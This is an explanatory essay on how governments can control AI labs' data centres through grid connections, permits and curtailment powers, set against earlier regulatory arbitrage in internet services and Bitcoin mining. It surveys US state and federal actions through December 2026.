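People compared the early internet to offshore banking. Members of the cypherpunks mailing list hoped that encryption would free people from government control, and a 1994 message to the list, *Re: Regulatory Arbitrage*, likened internet commerce to Eurodollars. The legal scholar Michael Froomkin developed the idea in *The Internet As A Source Of Regulatory Arbitrage* (1996). Anyone with a connection could deal with a computer in a country with different rules, and no single government could do much about it without giving up a large part of the internet's value.

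A Canadian murder case showed how this worked. In July 1993 a judge banned publication of details from Karla Homolka's trial, to avoid prejudicing her former husband's trial. Within days Canadians had set up an online discussion group about it. Some universities deleted the group from their servers, but their students could read it on foreign ones. A mailing list then sent out details through a Finnish service that hid senders' identities. When the list grew to 90% of the service's traffic and threatened to overwhelm it, the organisers moved the list to a computer in the United States. Canada prosecuted people for handing out photocopies of foreign articles, but apparently nobody for distributing electronic versions.

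The list could move easily because it was tiny. It needed only one computer with spare capacity, and suitable machines existed all over the world. An AI lab can send its weights just as easily, but it can't move the machines that run them as easily.

Froomkin saw limits to the argument. He expected the internet to have little effect on how governments regulate physical goods, and he expected income tax to survive because employers and banks report what people earn. He also thought a determined authoritarian state might build what he called a "Great Firewall of China", at a heavy economic cost. China later built one, and its economy kept growing.

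Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu took the case for government control much further in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), arguing that a state can regulate a foreign website through the local companies that connect it to users, such as internet providers, search engines and payment firms. For example, a government that cannot arrest the owner of an offshore casino can still tell domestic banks not to send money to the casino.

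Yahoo is one of their main examples. In 2000 a French court ordered it to stop French users from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American site. Yahoo protested that it could not tell where its users were, but experts told the court that it could locate most of them. Yahoo also had a French subsidiary, so it had something to lose in France. It soon removed most of the items from its auctions altogether, but denied that the ruling was the reason.

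Goldsmith and Wu's argument is stronger for AI data centres, because the local intermediary may be the electricity company. Users can often get round a blocked website, but a data centre that loses its grid supply cannot run unless it has its own generators.

### Leaving by contract, or threatening to

Large software companies have kept using arbitrage where a rule depends on legal form. Facebook had placed 1.5 billion users outside Europe under its Irish office, where taxes were low. This would have brought their data under the European Union's strict new privacy law. Shortly before the law took effect in 2018, Facebook rewrote its terms to make its American headquarters responsible for those users. It could not do the same for its European users, because the law protects people in the EU wherever the company is. Customers' location limited arbitrage in swaps in the same way.

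In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The EU passed the law in 2024, including obligations for developers of general-purpose models, and OpenAI still sells there.

Such an exit would have been easy to carry out, since OpenAI only had to stop serving European customers. But it would also have meant giving up one of the richest markets in the world, which may be why the threat lasted two days. Lobbying seems to have worked better. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had asked EU officials to soften parts of the bill, and that some of its suggestions were included in the text.

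Pollman describes a similar choice facing Bird, an electric scooter company. Bird could not grow by operating only in cities with favourable laws, because its business was on the streets of particular cities. After setbacks, it often used its customers' support to press officials for new rules, then returned under those rules. Pollman calls this regulatory entrepreneurship, meaning a business plan that relies on changing the law. For a lab that needs a particular site, this is a more realistic model than offshore banking, although few residents support a data centre as strongly as riders support scooters.

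### When the computers themselves moved

Bitcoin mining is the closest thing to a test of whether large-scale computing can move out of a government's reach. Miners run specialised machines that make enormous numbers of guesses, competing to add the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's shared ledger, and the winner receives new coins. The network's total guessing speed, called the hash rate, is a good measure of how many machines are running.

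China had about three quarters of the world's hash rate in September 2019 and a little under half by spring 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. That May the Chinese government announced a crackdown, and provinces began ordering mines to close. The global hash rate fell by 38% in June, roughly China's share. By December it was back to where it had been before the ban.

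By the end of August 2021, Cambridge put the American share at 35%, Kazakhstan's at 18% and Russia's at 11%. Miners had shipped their machines to wherever electricity was cheap. But some of the recovery came from new machines, so six months is only a rough estimate of how long the old ones took to move.

The data also has a serious weakness, because miners can disguise the internet addresses that Cambridge used to estimate their locations. Cambridge took these addresses from miners' connections to mining pools, which are groups that share their winnings. China's recorded share fell to zero in July and then jumped to about 22% in September. So many machines are unlikely to have left and come back in two months, and Cambridge's own explanation was that many miners had stayed in China and hidden their locations. Many miners did leave, but fewer than the first figures suggested.

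Kazakhstan soon had trouble supplying the newly arrived miners with electricity. Demand rose sharply in 2021, and that autumn the grid operator began rationing power to miners. In late January 2022 it cut them off completely for several days. The country's share of the hash rate had fallen to 13% that month, although political unrest had also led to an internet shutdown for part of January.

Moving therefore left the miners dependent on another government. They could ship their machines across a border in a few weeks, but the machines still needed electricity, and a country with a weak grid had good reason to switch them off first when power ran short. The miners' ability to leave also gave them no leverage over China, which had imposed the ban to get rid of them, not to bargain.

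### What makes an AI cluster harder to move

A mining machine needs almost nothing from its neighbours. It receives a small amount of data, makes its guesses and reports any success, so an owner can put ten machines in one country and a thousand in another without losing much. Chips training a large model depend on each other, so if a lab moved a tenth of them, both groups might be much less useful. (Developers are working on ways to spread training across distant sites.)

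Size also makes AI data centres harder to relocate. Cryptocurrency miners leaving China could divide their machines among many small sites, including old warehouses and shipping containers beside power stations. A lab replacing a gigawatt training campus needs most of that power in one place, and few grids have that much to spare.

Cooling is another obstacle. Most mining machines in 2021 needed only fans and outside air. The densest AI servers need liquid cooling, which requires pipes, pumps and heat exchangers that suit the particular equipment. A warehouse that was good enough for miners would need extensive rebuilding before it could hold these servers.

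Miners also have no customers in the usual sense. The Bitcoin network pays them the same wherever they are, and a miner who shuts down for a month loses that month's income but can start again as before. Businesses rely on a lab's models around the clock, and some must keep their data in a certain country. If the service stops for a month, many customers will switch to a competitor and may not return.

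Finally, miners could ship most of their machines without US permission, and their main worry was finding power. A lab would also have to find power, and to take its most advanced chips to China it would need a licence from the US government, which might be the government it was trying to escape.

The grid connection may be the most valuable thing cryptocurrency miners left behind. Several American mining companies have converted sites for AI or leased them to AI firms, because sites with a large power supply are hard to find. Companies can replace all the machines at these sites and keep using the grid connection. CoreWeave, the AI cloud provider, began as a cryptocurrency miner.

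| Industry | What moves | How fast | What stays behind | How governments respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Deposits and contracts, on paper | Hours for a deposit; one to two years for the big banks' swaps | Parent companies, many customers, dollar clearing | Regulate foreign subsidiaries, restrict market access, penalise banks that use dollar clearing |
| Software | Files, small servers, terms of service | Minutes for files; days or weeks for the rest | Customers, local offices, internet and payment companies | Give orders to local intermediaries, apply rules based on where users are |
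| Bitcoin mining | Machines | Weeks to months; the network recovered in about six months | Buildings, grid connections | Ban mining, ration or cut off power |
| AI | Weights, some workloads, and chips where export rules allow | Minutes to hours for weights; usually one to four years to replace a large site | Buildings, grid connections, permits, most customers | Control power and permits, license chip exports, regulate sales |

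## How can a government stop a data centre through the grid and permits?

A company that wants to open a large data centre in the United States needs permission to use the land, a grid connection, and permits for its generators and water. It gets these from several bodies, mostly local or state. Many of them can hold up a project before it is built, but far fewer can lawfully close a running data centre, and usually only in an emergency or if the operator has broken a rule.

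### From land purchase to power

A developer usually buys land, or an option on it, before getting permission to build. If local zoning does not already allow data centres, the city or county's elected officials vote on a change after public hearings. The process can take a few months to well over a year. The officials can refuse, or approve the project with conditions on matters such as noise, height and water use.

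Meanwhile, the developer asks the local utility to connect the site to the grid. The utility's engineers, often working with the regional operator of the high-voltage network, carry out a load study to see whether existing lines and substations can supply the site. If they cannot, the study lists the necessary upgrades, and the developer typically pays for some or all of them. Other projects may be ahead in the queue, and when a large one drops out, the engineers may have to redo the studies for those behind it.

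The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the transmission of electricity between states, suggests 60 to 90 days for the study in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). Building the upgrades takes longer. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia's huge cluster of data centres, told developers that a large new site might wait up to seven years to connect.

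The developer then signs a service agreement, which sets how much power the site can draw and when it can start. State utility commissions approve the standard terms, and some have made them much stricter. In July 2025 Ohio's commission required new large data centres in AEP Ohio's area to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, whether they use it or not, for up to twelve years. Requests to the utility fell from 30 gigawatts to 13, probably because many of the original ones were speculative.

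Backup generators need an air permit from a state or local agency, and a site with its own power station needs a stricter one. The federal Clean Air Act gives agencies a year to decide on a major new source of pollution once the application is complete. The site may also need a water agreement with the city or state. When all this is done, the utility switches on the power.

| Step | Who decides | Usual time | Power before opening | Power once running |
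|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City or county | Months to over a year | Refuse or attach conditions | Enforce the conditions |
| Load study and queue | Utility and grid operator | 60–90 days suggested for the study; the queue can add much more | Delay, require upgrades | Little, unless the site expands |
| Grid upgrades | Utility; often the state for major lines | Often years | Delay, charge for the work | Little |
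| Service agreement | Utility, on terms the state approves | Months | Require deposits and minimum payments | Cut power in emergencies or for a breach |
| Air permit | State or local agency | Up to a year for a major source | Refuse, limit emissions and running hours | Fine the operator, seek a court order, refuse renewal |
| Water | City utility or state | Months | Refuse or cap supply | Restrict use in a drought |

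A government can reverse some of these decisions, but usually only early. In most states, a developer who holds a valid permit and has spent heavily in reliance on it gains a vested right to finish the project, even if the zoning later changes.

### How Texas paused its queue

Texas has used its control of the grid on a much larger scale than any county could. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility commission and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, to audit every data centre in the connection process. No project could move forward until the audit was finished, and the two bodies would deny a connection to any project that failed to comply, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

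ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was considering requests for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record peak demand. About 90% of the new requests came from data centres. If that share applies to the whole amount, data centres had requested around fourteen times as much power in Texas alone as the 30 gigawatts Epoch AI expects all American AI data centres to need by late 2027. Most of these projects will never be built, but serious developers have to wait in the same queue, and the state decides how to sort it.

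The order immediately led ERCOT to postpone Batch Zero, the first round of a new system for studying grid-connection requests in groups (DLA Piper, *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit*, 2026). Applications had closed on 10 July, and developers were due to learn their classification on 7 August. The state's utility commission had approved the new system only in June. ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centres (Weber, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*, 2026) and aimed to finish by December (Weber, *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December*, 2026).

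The audit covers electricity, water, public subsidies, effects on neighbours, and who owns or controls each project. The ownership answers may not show which lab uses a site, because a lab that rents a building neither owns nor controls it.

In September, while the audit was under way, Texas made grid connections cheaper. A draft rule from March would have imposed "substantial financial obligations" on large users, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*. The final version dropped a non-refundable interconnection fee and extended the deadlines for starting to use power, DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*. Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026) puts the abandoned fee at $50,000 per megawatt. That would have been $50 million for a one-gigawatt campus, which costs tens of billions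 to build and equip. A fee of that size might deter a speculator, but it would give the state hardly any power over a lab, which could easily lose more money from a four-month pause.

### What Washington controls and what the states control

In most of the US, the states share control of the grid with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC has much less authority over ERCOT's grid, which lies within Texas. In October 2025 the US Energy Secretary asked FERC to consider standard national procedures for connecting large users. The proposal worried state regulators, who saw connections to retail customers as their responsibility.

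FERC responded on 18 June 2026 with orders to six regional grid operators. It claimed less authority than the proposal might have given it. According to the law firm White & Case, it expressly declined to assert any new jurisdiction over large-load interconnections. In the order covering California, FERC found that it had exclusive authority over how transmission companies study service for large users, including the network upgrades needed. It suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, connected at more than 69 kilovolts.

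The states kept the powers most useful for refusing a site. They still regulate where developers build a data centre, which companies may supply it with electricity, and the terms of those retail sales. FERC also said that its reforms should not disrupt existing commercial arrangements, which limits the reforms' use against projects with signed agreements.

A dispute over PJM, the largest American grid operator, soon tested this division. PJM covers Washington, D.C., and all or part of thirteen states, including Virginia. It wanted to connect large users that had not supplied new power plants to match their demand, on condition that it could cut their power during a shortage. FERC rejected most of this plan on 9 October 2026 because the rules for cutting power intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection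 plan*). SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) reports that the decision left the matter largely to the states.

PJM's independent market monitor had earlier asked FERC to rule that PJM could add large data centres only when it could serve them reliably. FERC denied the complaint because the monitor had not shown that PJM's existing rules were unreasonable or that PJM was breaking them, according to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM LL Complaint* (2026). FERC did not rule that PJM must connect everyone, but its decision leaves a grid operator worried about shortages without a clear federal instruction to refuse new sites.

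In November PJM proposed reviewing new data centres and new power plants together in a one-year study (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That is much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC suggested in June, though the combined review would cover more.

No single American official controls the whole process. A president trying to help a favoured lab could press for faster studies but could not easily make a county rezone land. A governor has more ways to stop a project, but the lab can build its next one in another state. The Texas pause affected so many companies because Texas has its own grid, plenty of land and an unusually large share of the planned sites.

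### Cutting the power of a running site

Curtailment means temporarily cutting a connected user's electricity, by order or agreement. Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, provides for several kinds.

The law's standards for new connections apply to sites that would draw more than 75 megawatts, unless the utility commission chooses a lower threshold. A large AI campus may use ten times as much. A customer above the threshold must tell the utility about its backup generators if they can meet at least half of the site's demand. In a severe shortage, once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves available on the market, it can have the utility order such a customer either to run its generators or to cut its demand. The law does not excuse the customer from pollution limits, so a customer whose air permit doesn't let it run the generators may have to cut its demand.

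If the shortage gets worse, ERCOT orders utilities to disconnect customers to keep the grid from collapsing. This is called firm load shed. For sites connected at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025, Senate Bill 6 requires utilities to be able to curtail them during firm load shed and to install any necessary equipment before connecting them. Certain critical industrial and gas facilities are exempt. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* describes all other such sites as subject to curtailment. The utility should coordinate with the customer where feasible, but the customer cannot refuse.

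The law also creates a voluntary service in which ERCOT pays large users to reduce demand when it expects an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

Texas can use these powers only in a real emergency, which normally ends within hours or days. It can't turn off a data centre just because it is unhappy with the lab inside. A lab can prepare for a shutdown by buying generators, saving its training progress often, and moving customers' requests to other sites. The harm from a shutdown this short is tiny compared with the three years of lost profit in the earlier worked example.

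Texas now requires new sites to accept equipment for remote curtailment before they receive any power. A government could use that equipment for other purposes without adding hardware, but it would need new legal authority. The federal government also has emergency powers. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Secretary authorised grid operators, including ERCOT, to have data centres run their backup generators.

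Developers sometimes agree to curtailment in return for a quicker connection. In December 2025 FERC told PJM to offer new kinds of service to data centres sited beside power plants. Under one option, the customer gets grid power only when lines have room and there is no emergency, and avoids a charge for generating capacity, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. A lab racing its competitors may well accept a few days a year without grid power to open a year sooner. Agreeing to curtailment gives the grid operator more control over the site, but only for reasons set out in the contract.

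### Ireland's terms for a connection

Ireland has gone further than most American states in using the grid to win concessions. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015. In November 2021 the national energy regulator told the grid companies to judge data centres applying for a connection by their location, whether they would provide their own power, and whether they could reduce demand on request. The grid operator, EirGrid, then largely stopped offering new connections around Dublin.

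Under a policy the regulator published in December 2025, a new data centre must provide generation or storage, on its site or nearby, to match the power it wants from the grid. Within six years, it must also be meeting at least 80% of its yearly demand from new renewable projects in Ireland. A company that wants a 100-megawatt connection therefore has to pay for something close to a 100-megawatt power plant as well as the data centre.

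Few developers would volunteer for such terms, but Ireland could demand them because companies had strong reasons to be there, including their European headquarters and existing data centres, and because one national regulator controlled the connections. An American developer that dislikes one state's terms can ask another state for better ones. But Ireland's demands apply to new connections and concern only electricity, not what companies run on the computers.

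### Building a private power station

A lab facing a long wait for a grid connection can build its own power plant, but it then needs fuel, machines and permits, each of which gives someone else some control.

Most such projects burn natural gas, so they need a pipeline connection. FERC has to approve new pipelines that cross state lines. Gas can also run short in severe cold, when regulators usually put homes and hospitals ahead of industrial users. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines, and by 2025 some buyers faced waits of several years. Smaller turbines are easier to get but usually less efficient.

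A data centre that takes over an existing power plant's output can still need state approval. Under Senate Bill 6, a large new data centre that wants to share a site with an existing Texas generator under a net metering arrangement generally needs a review. ERCOT has up to 120 days to study the effects, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas then has 60 days to approve the plan, deny it or set conditions. If the commission misses the deadline, the plan is approved automatically. The commission has adopted a rule for these cases. In July 2026 it let an AI data centre connect beside a wind farm on condition that the site could cut its demand rapidly in a grid emergency (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*).

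xAI has relied on private generation more visibly than any other lab. The local grid could not supply its first Colossus site in Memphis quickly enough in 2024, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. By April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, had counted 35 of them in aerial photographs, with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts. None had an air permit. The county health department took the view that turbines staying less than a year did not need one.

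In July 2025 the department granted a permit for 15 turbines with a capacity of 247 megawatts. By then, a new substation was supplying some of the site's power. The group appealed on behalf of local residents, who had complained about more pollution in an already heavily polluted area.

xAI put the turbines for its second site, Colossus 2, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Regulators there also let temporary turbines run without a permit. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency declined to treat portable turbines as mobile engines, which undercut the argument for exempting them. Mississippi's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines in March, with a capacity of roughly 1.2 gigawatts. In April the civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI over the turbines that had been running in Southaven without permits.

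The local agencies could have delayed both sites by holding up their air permits, but they chose not to because they wanted the investment. Their legal power therefore gave them little actual leverage. The main threat to the sites came from residents and campaigners, who can also sue under the Clean Air Act.

The financial penalties may not deter a company this size. The maximum is a little over $120,000 a day for each violation, or around $45 million for a violation lasting a year, while Anthropic is paying $15 billion a year to rent the first Colossus site. A court could impose far larger penalties by counting each turbine separately, but an order to stop running the turbines would still be a greater threat. It would hurt the tenant as well as the owner, even if the tenant had never dealt with the regulator.

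### What the law stops officials from doing

American utilities generally have a duty to serve, which means they must supply customers in their area on reasonable terms and cannot turn one away because they disapprove of it. A utility can make a data centre pay for upgrades and wait until there is enough power, but it should treat similar customers alike. City-owned utilities and cooperatives often have more freedom. In Texas, Senate Bill 6 expressly lets them add their own requirements for large users.

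Courts can also overturn decisions that an agency had no authority to make, could not justify with evidence, or reached by the wrong procedure. A developer can lose an approval this way. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for Prince William Digital Gateway, a planned complex of up to 37 data centres, because the county had not given proper public notice of the hearings.

A lab would probably find it easier to challenge the disconnection of a running site than a delay to a new one. A disconnection happens on a particular day, causes obvious harm, and needs a legal reason. A judge can block it within days. A slow load study involves no single event for the lab to challenge, and the utility may have good engineering reasons for it. Even if an official has quietly asked for the delay, the lab may struggle to prove it.

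The Supreme Court has also limited what governments can demand in exchange for a permit. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a family wanted to replace their beach house, and the state would agree only if they let the public walk across their beach. The Court required an "essential nexus" between the condition and the harm that would have justified refusing the permit. The state's condition failed this test because the state had said it was protecting the view of the sea from the road, and letting people walk along the beach did not improve that view.

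*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added that the demand must be roughly proportional to the project's effects. The city had asked a shop owner to give up land for drainage and a cycle path before she could expand, without showing that the path would offset the extra traffic. In 2013 the Court extended these tests to demands for money. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), which concerned a $23,420 traffic fee for putting a manufactured home on a plot, it ruled that fees set by legislation are not exempt. It did not decide whether a standard fee for a whole class of projects must be tailored to each project.

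Under these rulings, a county could charge a data centre for road damage caused by its construction lorries. The county would have trouble justifying a $100 million payment into a general fund for AI safety, because the building's effect on the neighbourhood has little to do with what a model might do elsewhere.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned government pressure on intermediaries. The National Rifle Association (NRA) said that Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, had offered to overlook insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with the NRA. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment by coercing private companies to punish the NRA's speech. The ruling would cover a governor who told a utility to cut off a lab because its model had criticised the governor. The Pentagon's pressure on its contractors over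 Anthropic in 2026 raised a related issue.

In 2025 an appeals court gave Vullo immunity from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Officials can still criticise a company, urge others to avoid it, and enforce laws it has broken. A lab would have to show that an official made a threat and that the threat was connected to the lab's speech.

### Could a permit control how a model behaves?

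No American court appears to have ruled on whether a county can approve a data centre on condition that no model running there gives medical advice, but a county that tried this would face several objections.

A county or utility commission that blocked a data centre because of how a lab's models behave would probably lose in court for exceeding its authority. Counties have only the powers their state gives them, and zoning laws govern land use. Utility commissions regulate prices, reliability and service. A state legislature could remove this objection by passing a law that links permits to model behaviour, but the law might then conflict with federal law or place too heavy a burden on business in other states.

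*Nollan* and *Dolan* might not help the lab much, because they protect property and a promise about a model's answers is not obviously property. The lab would more likely rely on the First Amendment, which generally bars a government from making someone give up protected speech to receive a benefit. That argument depends on whether a model's output is protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech, in an early ruling in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

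A rule that a model must not criticise the governor would almost certainly fail in court, but conditions that have less to do with speech would have a better chance. A state might require an operator to secure its servers against theft, report serious incidents, or let inspectors confirm how many chips are on the site. These conditions resemble ordinary rules for hazardous industries.

A lab might also agree to a condition that it could defeat in court. Developers often sign agreements with local governments that go beyond what the law requires, because a lawsuit would delay the project and annoy the officials whose help they need. If both sides get what they want, there may be nobody with legal standing who wants to sue. The promise might still be hard to enforce if the developer signed it but a tenant ran the model.

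## What have governments obtained by withholding sites?

American towns, states and members of Congress have asked for three kinds of terms in return for letting companies build data centres. Local terms deal with a site's effects on its neighbours, such as electricity bills, water, noise and payments to the community. Industrial terms deal with jobs and investment. Terms about AI itself might include a safety review before a company releases a model, or limits on what customers can do with it. By December 2026, governments had won many local terms and some promises about jobs, but no government appears to have won any terms about AI itself by withholding a site.

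### New York's pause

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to pause permits for large data centres. She ordered the state's environmental agency to stop work on discretionary permits, which officials are free to refuse, for any data centre able to use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until another state agency finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul has said this will take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026).

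The pause has some large gaps. It covers only projects whose applications the agency had not declared complete by 14 July, according to PoliticsNY's *New York pauses permits for largest data centers* (2026). It also doesn't affect local permits, so developers can keep working on zoning during the pause. Sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research are exempt. In June the state legislature passed a stricter bill, with a one-year pause starting at 20 megawatts. The Rockland County Business Journal expected Hochul to veto it now that the order was in place.

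MeriTalk SLG reports that state officials are using the time to write environmental standards, protections for other electricity customers and a framework for community investment. Hochul also wants lawmakers to end the sales tax exemption and other subsidies for data centres. These conditions are all local, and a rich developer could pay to meet most of them.

According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the order cites nearly 12 gigawatts of data centre requests in New York's connection queue as of May 2026, more than 8 of which arrived in 2025. That is a lot for New York, but only about a fortieth of the requests waiting in Texas. A lab whose New York project stalls has many other places to try.

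### The votes of 3 November

Many towns and counties acted before New York did. In March 2026, more than 100 communities had moratoriums (temporary bans) on data centres and 12 states were considering statewide ones, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

Voters in ten states then decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centres in the midterm elections, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the industry lost all but one. Bloomberg's *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) reports that more than 40 restrictions passed, including at least 17 total bans. The outlets probably counted slightly different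 sets of measures.

These places were not a random sample, since measures usually reach the ballot where people are already angry. But national polls also find that most people oppose having a data centre nearby. In Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026), 71% of Americans said they would oppose one near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. In a September Pew survey, about three in five respondents did not want one in their community.

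Opposition was also holding up a large amount of construction. Data Center Watch, a monitor run by an AI intelligence firm and cited by Liu and colleagues, counted at least 106 data centres blocked or delayed amid local opposition in the first half of 2026, with planned investment of about $198 billion. At Epoch AI's cost estimates, that investment would build about five gigawatts of computing capacity if it includes the chips, or about sixteen if it covers only land and buildings. Either would be a substantial share of what the industry is expected to need by late 2027. However, the count combines blocked projects with delayed ones, and developers may have revived some of the blocked projects in other counties.

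A town that bans every data centre, whatever the terms, gets no concessions. Its ban may give other towns more leverage, because a company that has just lost a vote in one place has more reason to believe a threat of refusal in the next.

### What the companies offered

Companies had started making promises well before the elections. In January 2026 OpenAI pledged that its Stargate data centres would not raise electricity prices for people living nearby, joining companies such as Microsoft, according to Semafor's *OpenAI vows not to increase consumers' energy prices* (2026). By October Amazon had stopped asking for non-disclosure agreements about planned sites. These agreements had given the industry a reputation for backroom deals.

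Two days after the vote, OpenAI announced its National Community Compact in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. Every future campus that the company owns and operates will have a local agreement with a common set of commitments:

- OpenAI will pay the full cost of its electricity and of the infrastructure needed to serve the site. Before major spending begins, it will also provide financial guarantees to protect other customers if the project shrinks or fails.
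- Each campus will have a water plan, and OpenAI will publish the site's water and electricity use.
- Independent noise studies will come out before the site opens and every year afterwards.
- OpenAI will not ask public officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, apart from narrow protections for security information and trade secrets.
- The company will publish the number of jobs it expects to create, work with unions and training providers, and fund local priorities that residents help choose.

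Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026) presents the compact as a reaction to the election. OpenAI says it was already working on the pledges (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says it will protect local resources*). That is plausible, since few companies could draft such a document in two days, but the pledges may still have been a response to opposition that OpenAI had been able to watch grow for at least a year.

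The words "owns and operates" matter because OpenAI mostly rents its computing, and a town where OpenAI is only a tenant may not be covered by any of these promises. OpenAI does seem willing to go further in some cases. It is working on an Ohio Community Compact for an AI campus that the developer SB Energy is building in southern Ohio, partly on federal land at a former uranium enrichment plant.

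The promises are also voluntary. A county could make them binding by writing them into a development agreement, but a promise made only in a press release would be hard to enforce in court. The minimum payments that Ohio's utility commission imposed in 2025 are much more binding.

Local terms, including jobs and training, are fairly easy to win because they are cheap for the company. A noise study or a new school costs far less than a few months' delay. Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, told Bloomberg he expects companies to offer more visible benefits, such as paved roads, ballparks and hospital improvements. A requirement to delay a model for a safety review would cost much more, because it could affect the lab's sales everywhere.

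### Why the level of government matters

The United States has more than 3,000 counties. If one refuses a lab, the lab loses only the difference in value between that site and the next best one. In the earlier worked example, this was between $1 billion and $11 billion, depending on how soon the other site was ready. A county can ask for a share of that sum, but it could not use this leverage to change how the lab develops its models, even if the law did not limit what a permit can require.

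| Level | How a lab can get round a refusal | Use of the power in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Town or county | Build in another county | Moratoriums and outright bans |
| State | Build in another state | New York's permit pause, Texas's audit |
| Federal | Build abroad, if it can find chips and power | Faster federal reviews, rules on grid costs |

This changes if many places refuse at once. Each new ban removes an alternative, so the remaining communities can ask for more, even without coordinating. States could have a larger effect. Democrats who campaigned on pausing or restricting data centres won governorships in at least nine states, including Georgia, Texas and New Mexico. During the campaign, Gina Hinojosa, now governor-elect of Texas, called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet to pass restrictions, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*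 (Ruddock, 2026). A long pause in Texas would be much harder to avoid than New York's because so much of the planned capacity is in Texas.

Governors who restrict data centres will lose projects to any state that welcomes them, and their campaign promises were mostly about pauses, energy and tax. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which the research group Good Jobs First projects will cost nearly $3.3 billion. Such demands could cost the industry a lot of money without affecting its models.

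If a national rule denies a lab sites, the lab can only go abroad, and as the first section showed, there is far too little spare computing there to replace what the largest labs use at home. The US federal government is therefore in by far the strongest position to make demands about AI itself. In 2026 it mainly used that position to help companies build faster.

### The permitting law

Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act in September 2026. The Senate passed it on 19 November by 62 votes to 33, with 15 Democrats in favour (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). The House approved it at the start of December. President Trump signed it on 3 December (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026).

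The infrastructure permitting law that President Trump signed limits lawsuits over permits, and narrows and shortens federal environmental reviews. It also gives the federal government more authority to approve large transmission lines (Geman 2026, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*). These changes should help data centres get power, though the law also covers many other kinds of project.

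In return, large data centres have to pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the sponsors, cites a consultancy's estimate that data centres could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under existing policy. Energy Secretary Chris Wright described a tougher rule to reporters, saying that anyone developing a data centre has "got to develop power to supply it", according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). Federal agencies still have to work out the details.

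This is probably the biggest local term that anyone has won, and a company can't avoid it by moving to the next state. The industry can still afford it, since the extra $35 billion, spread across all companies over ten years, is slightly less than the cost of building and equipping a single one-gigawatt campus.

Some critics think the law protects households too little. Kircher and Cha (2026), in *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability*, point out that the payment rules cover only electricity. A gas company could still charge its other customers for a pipeline to a data centre's private power station, and demand from data centres could raise the price of gas for everyone. They also object that the law removes chances for communities to comment on where data centres go.

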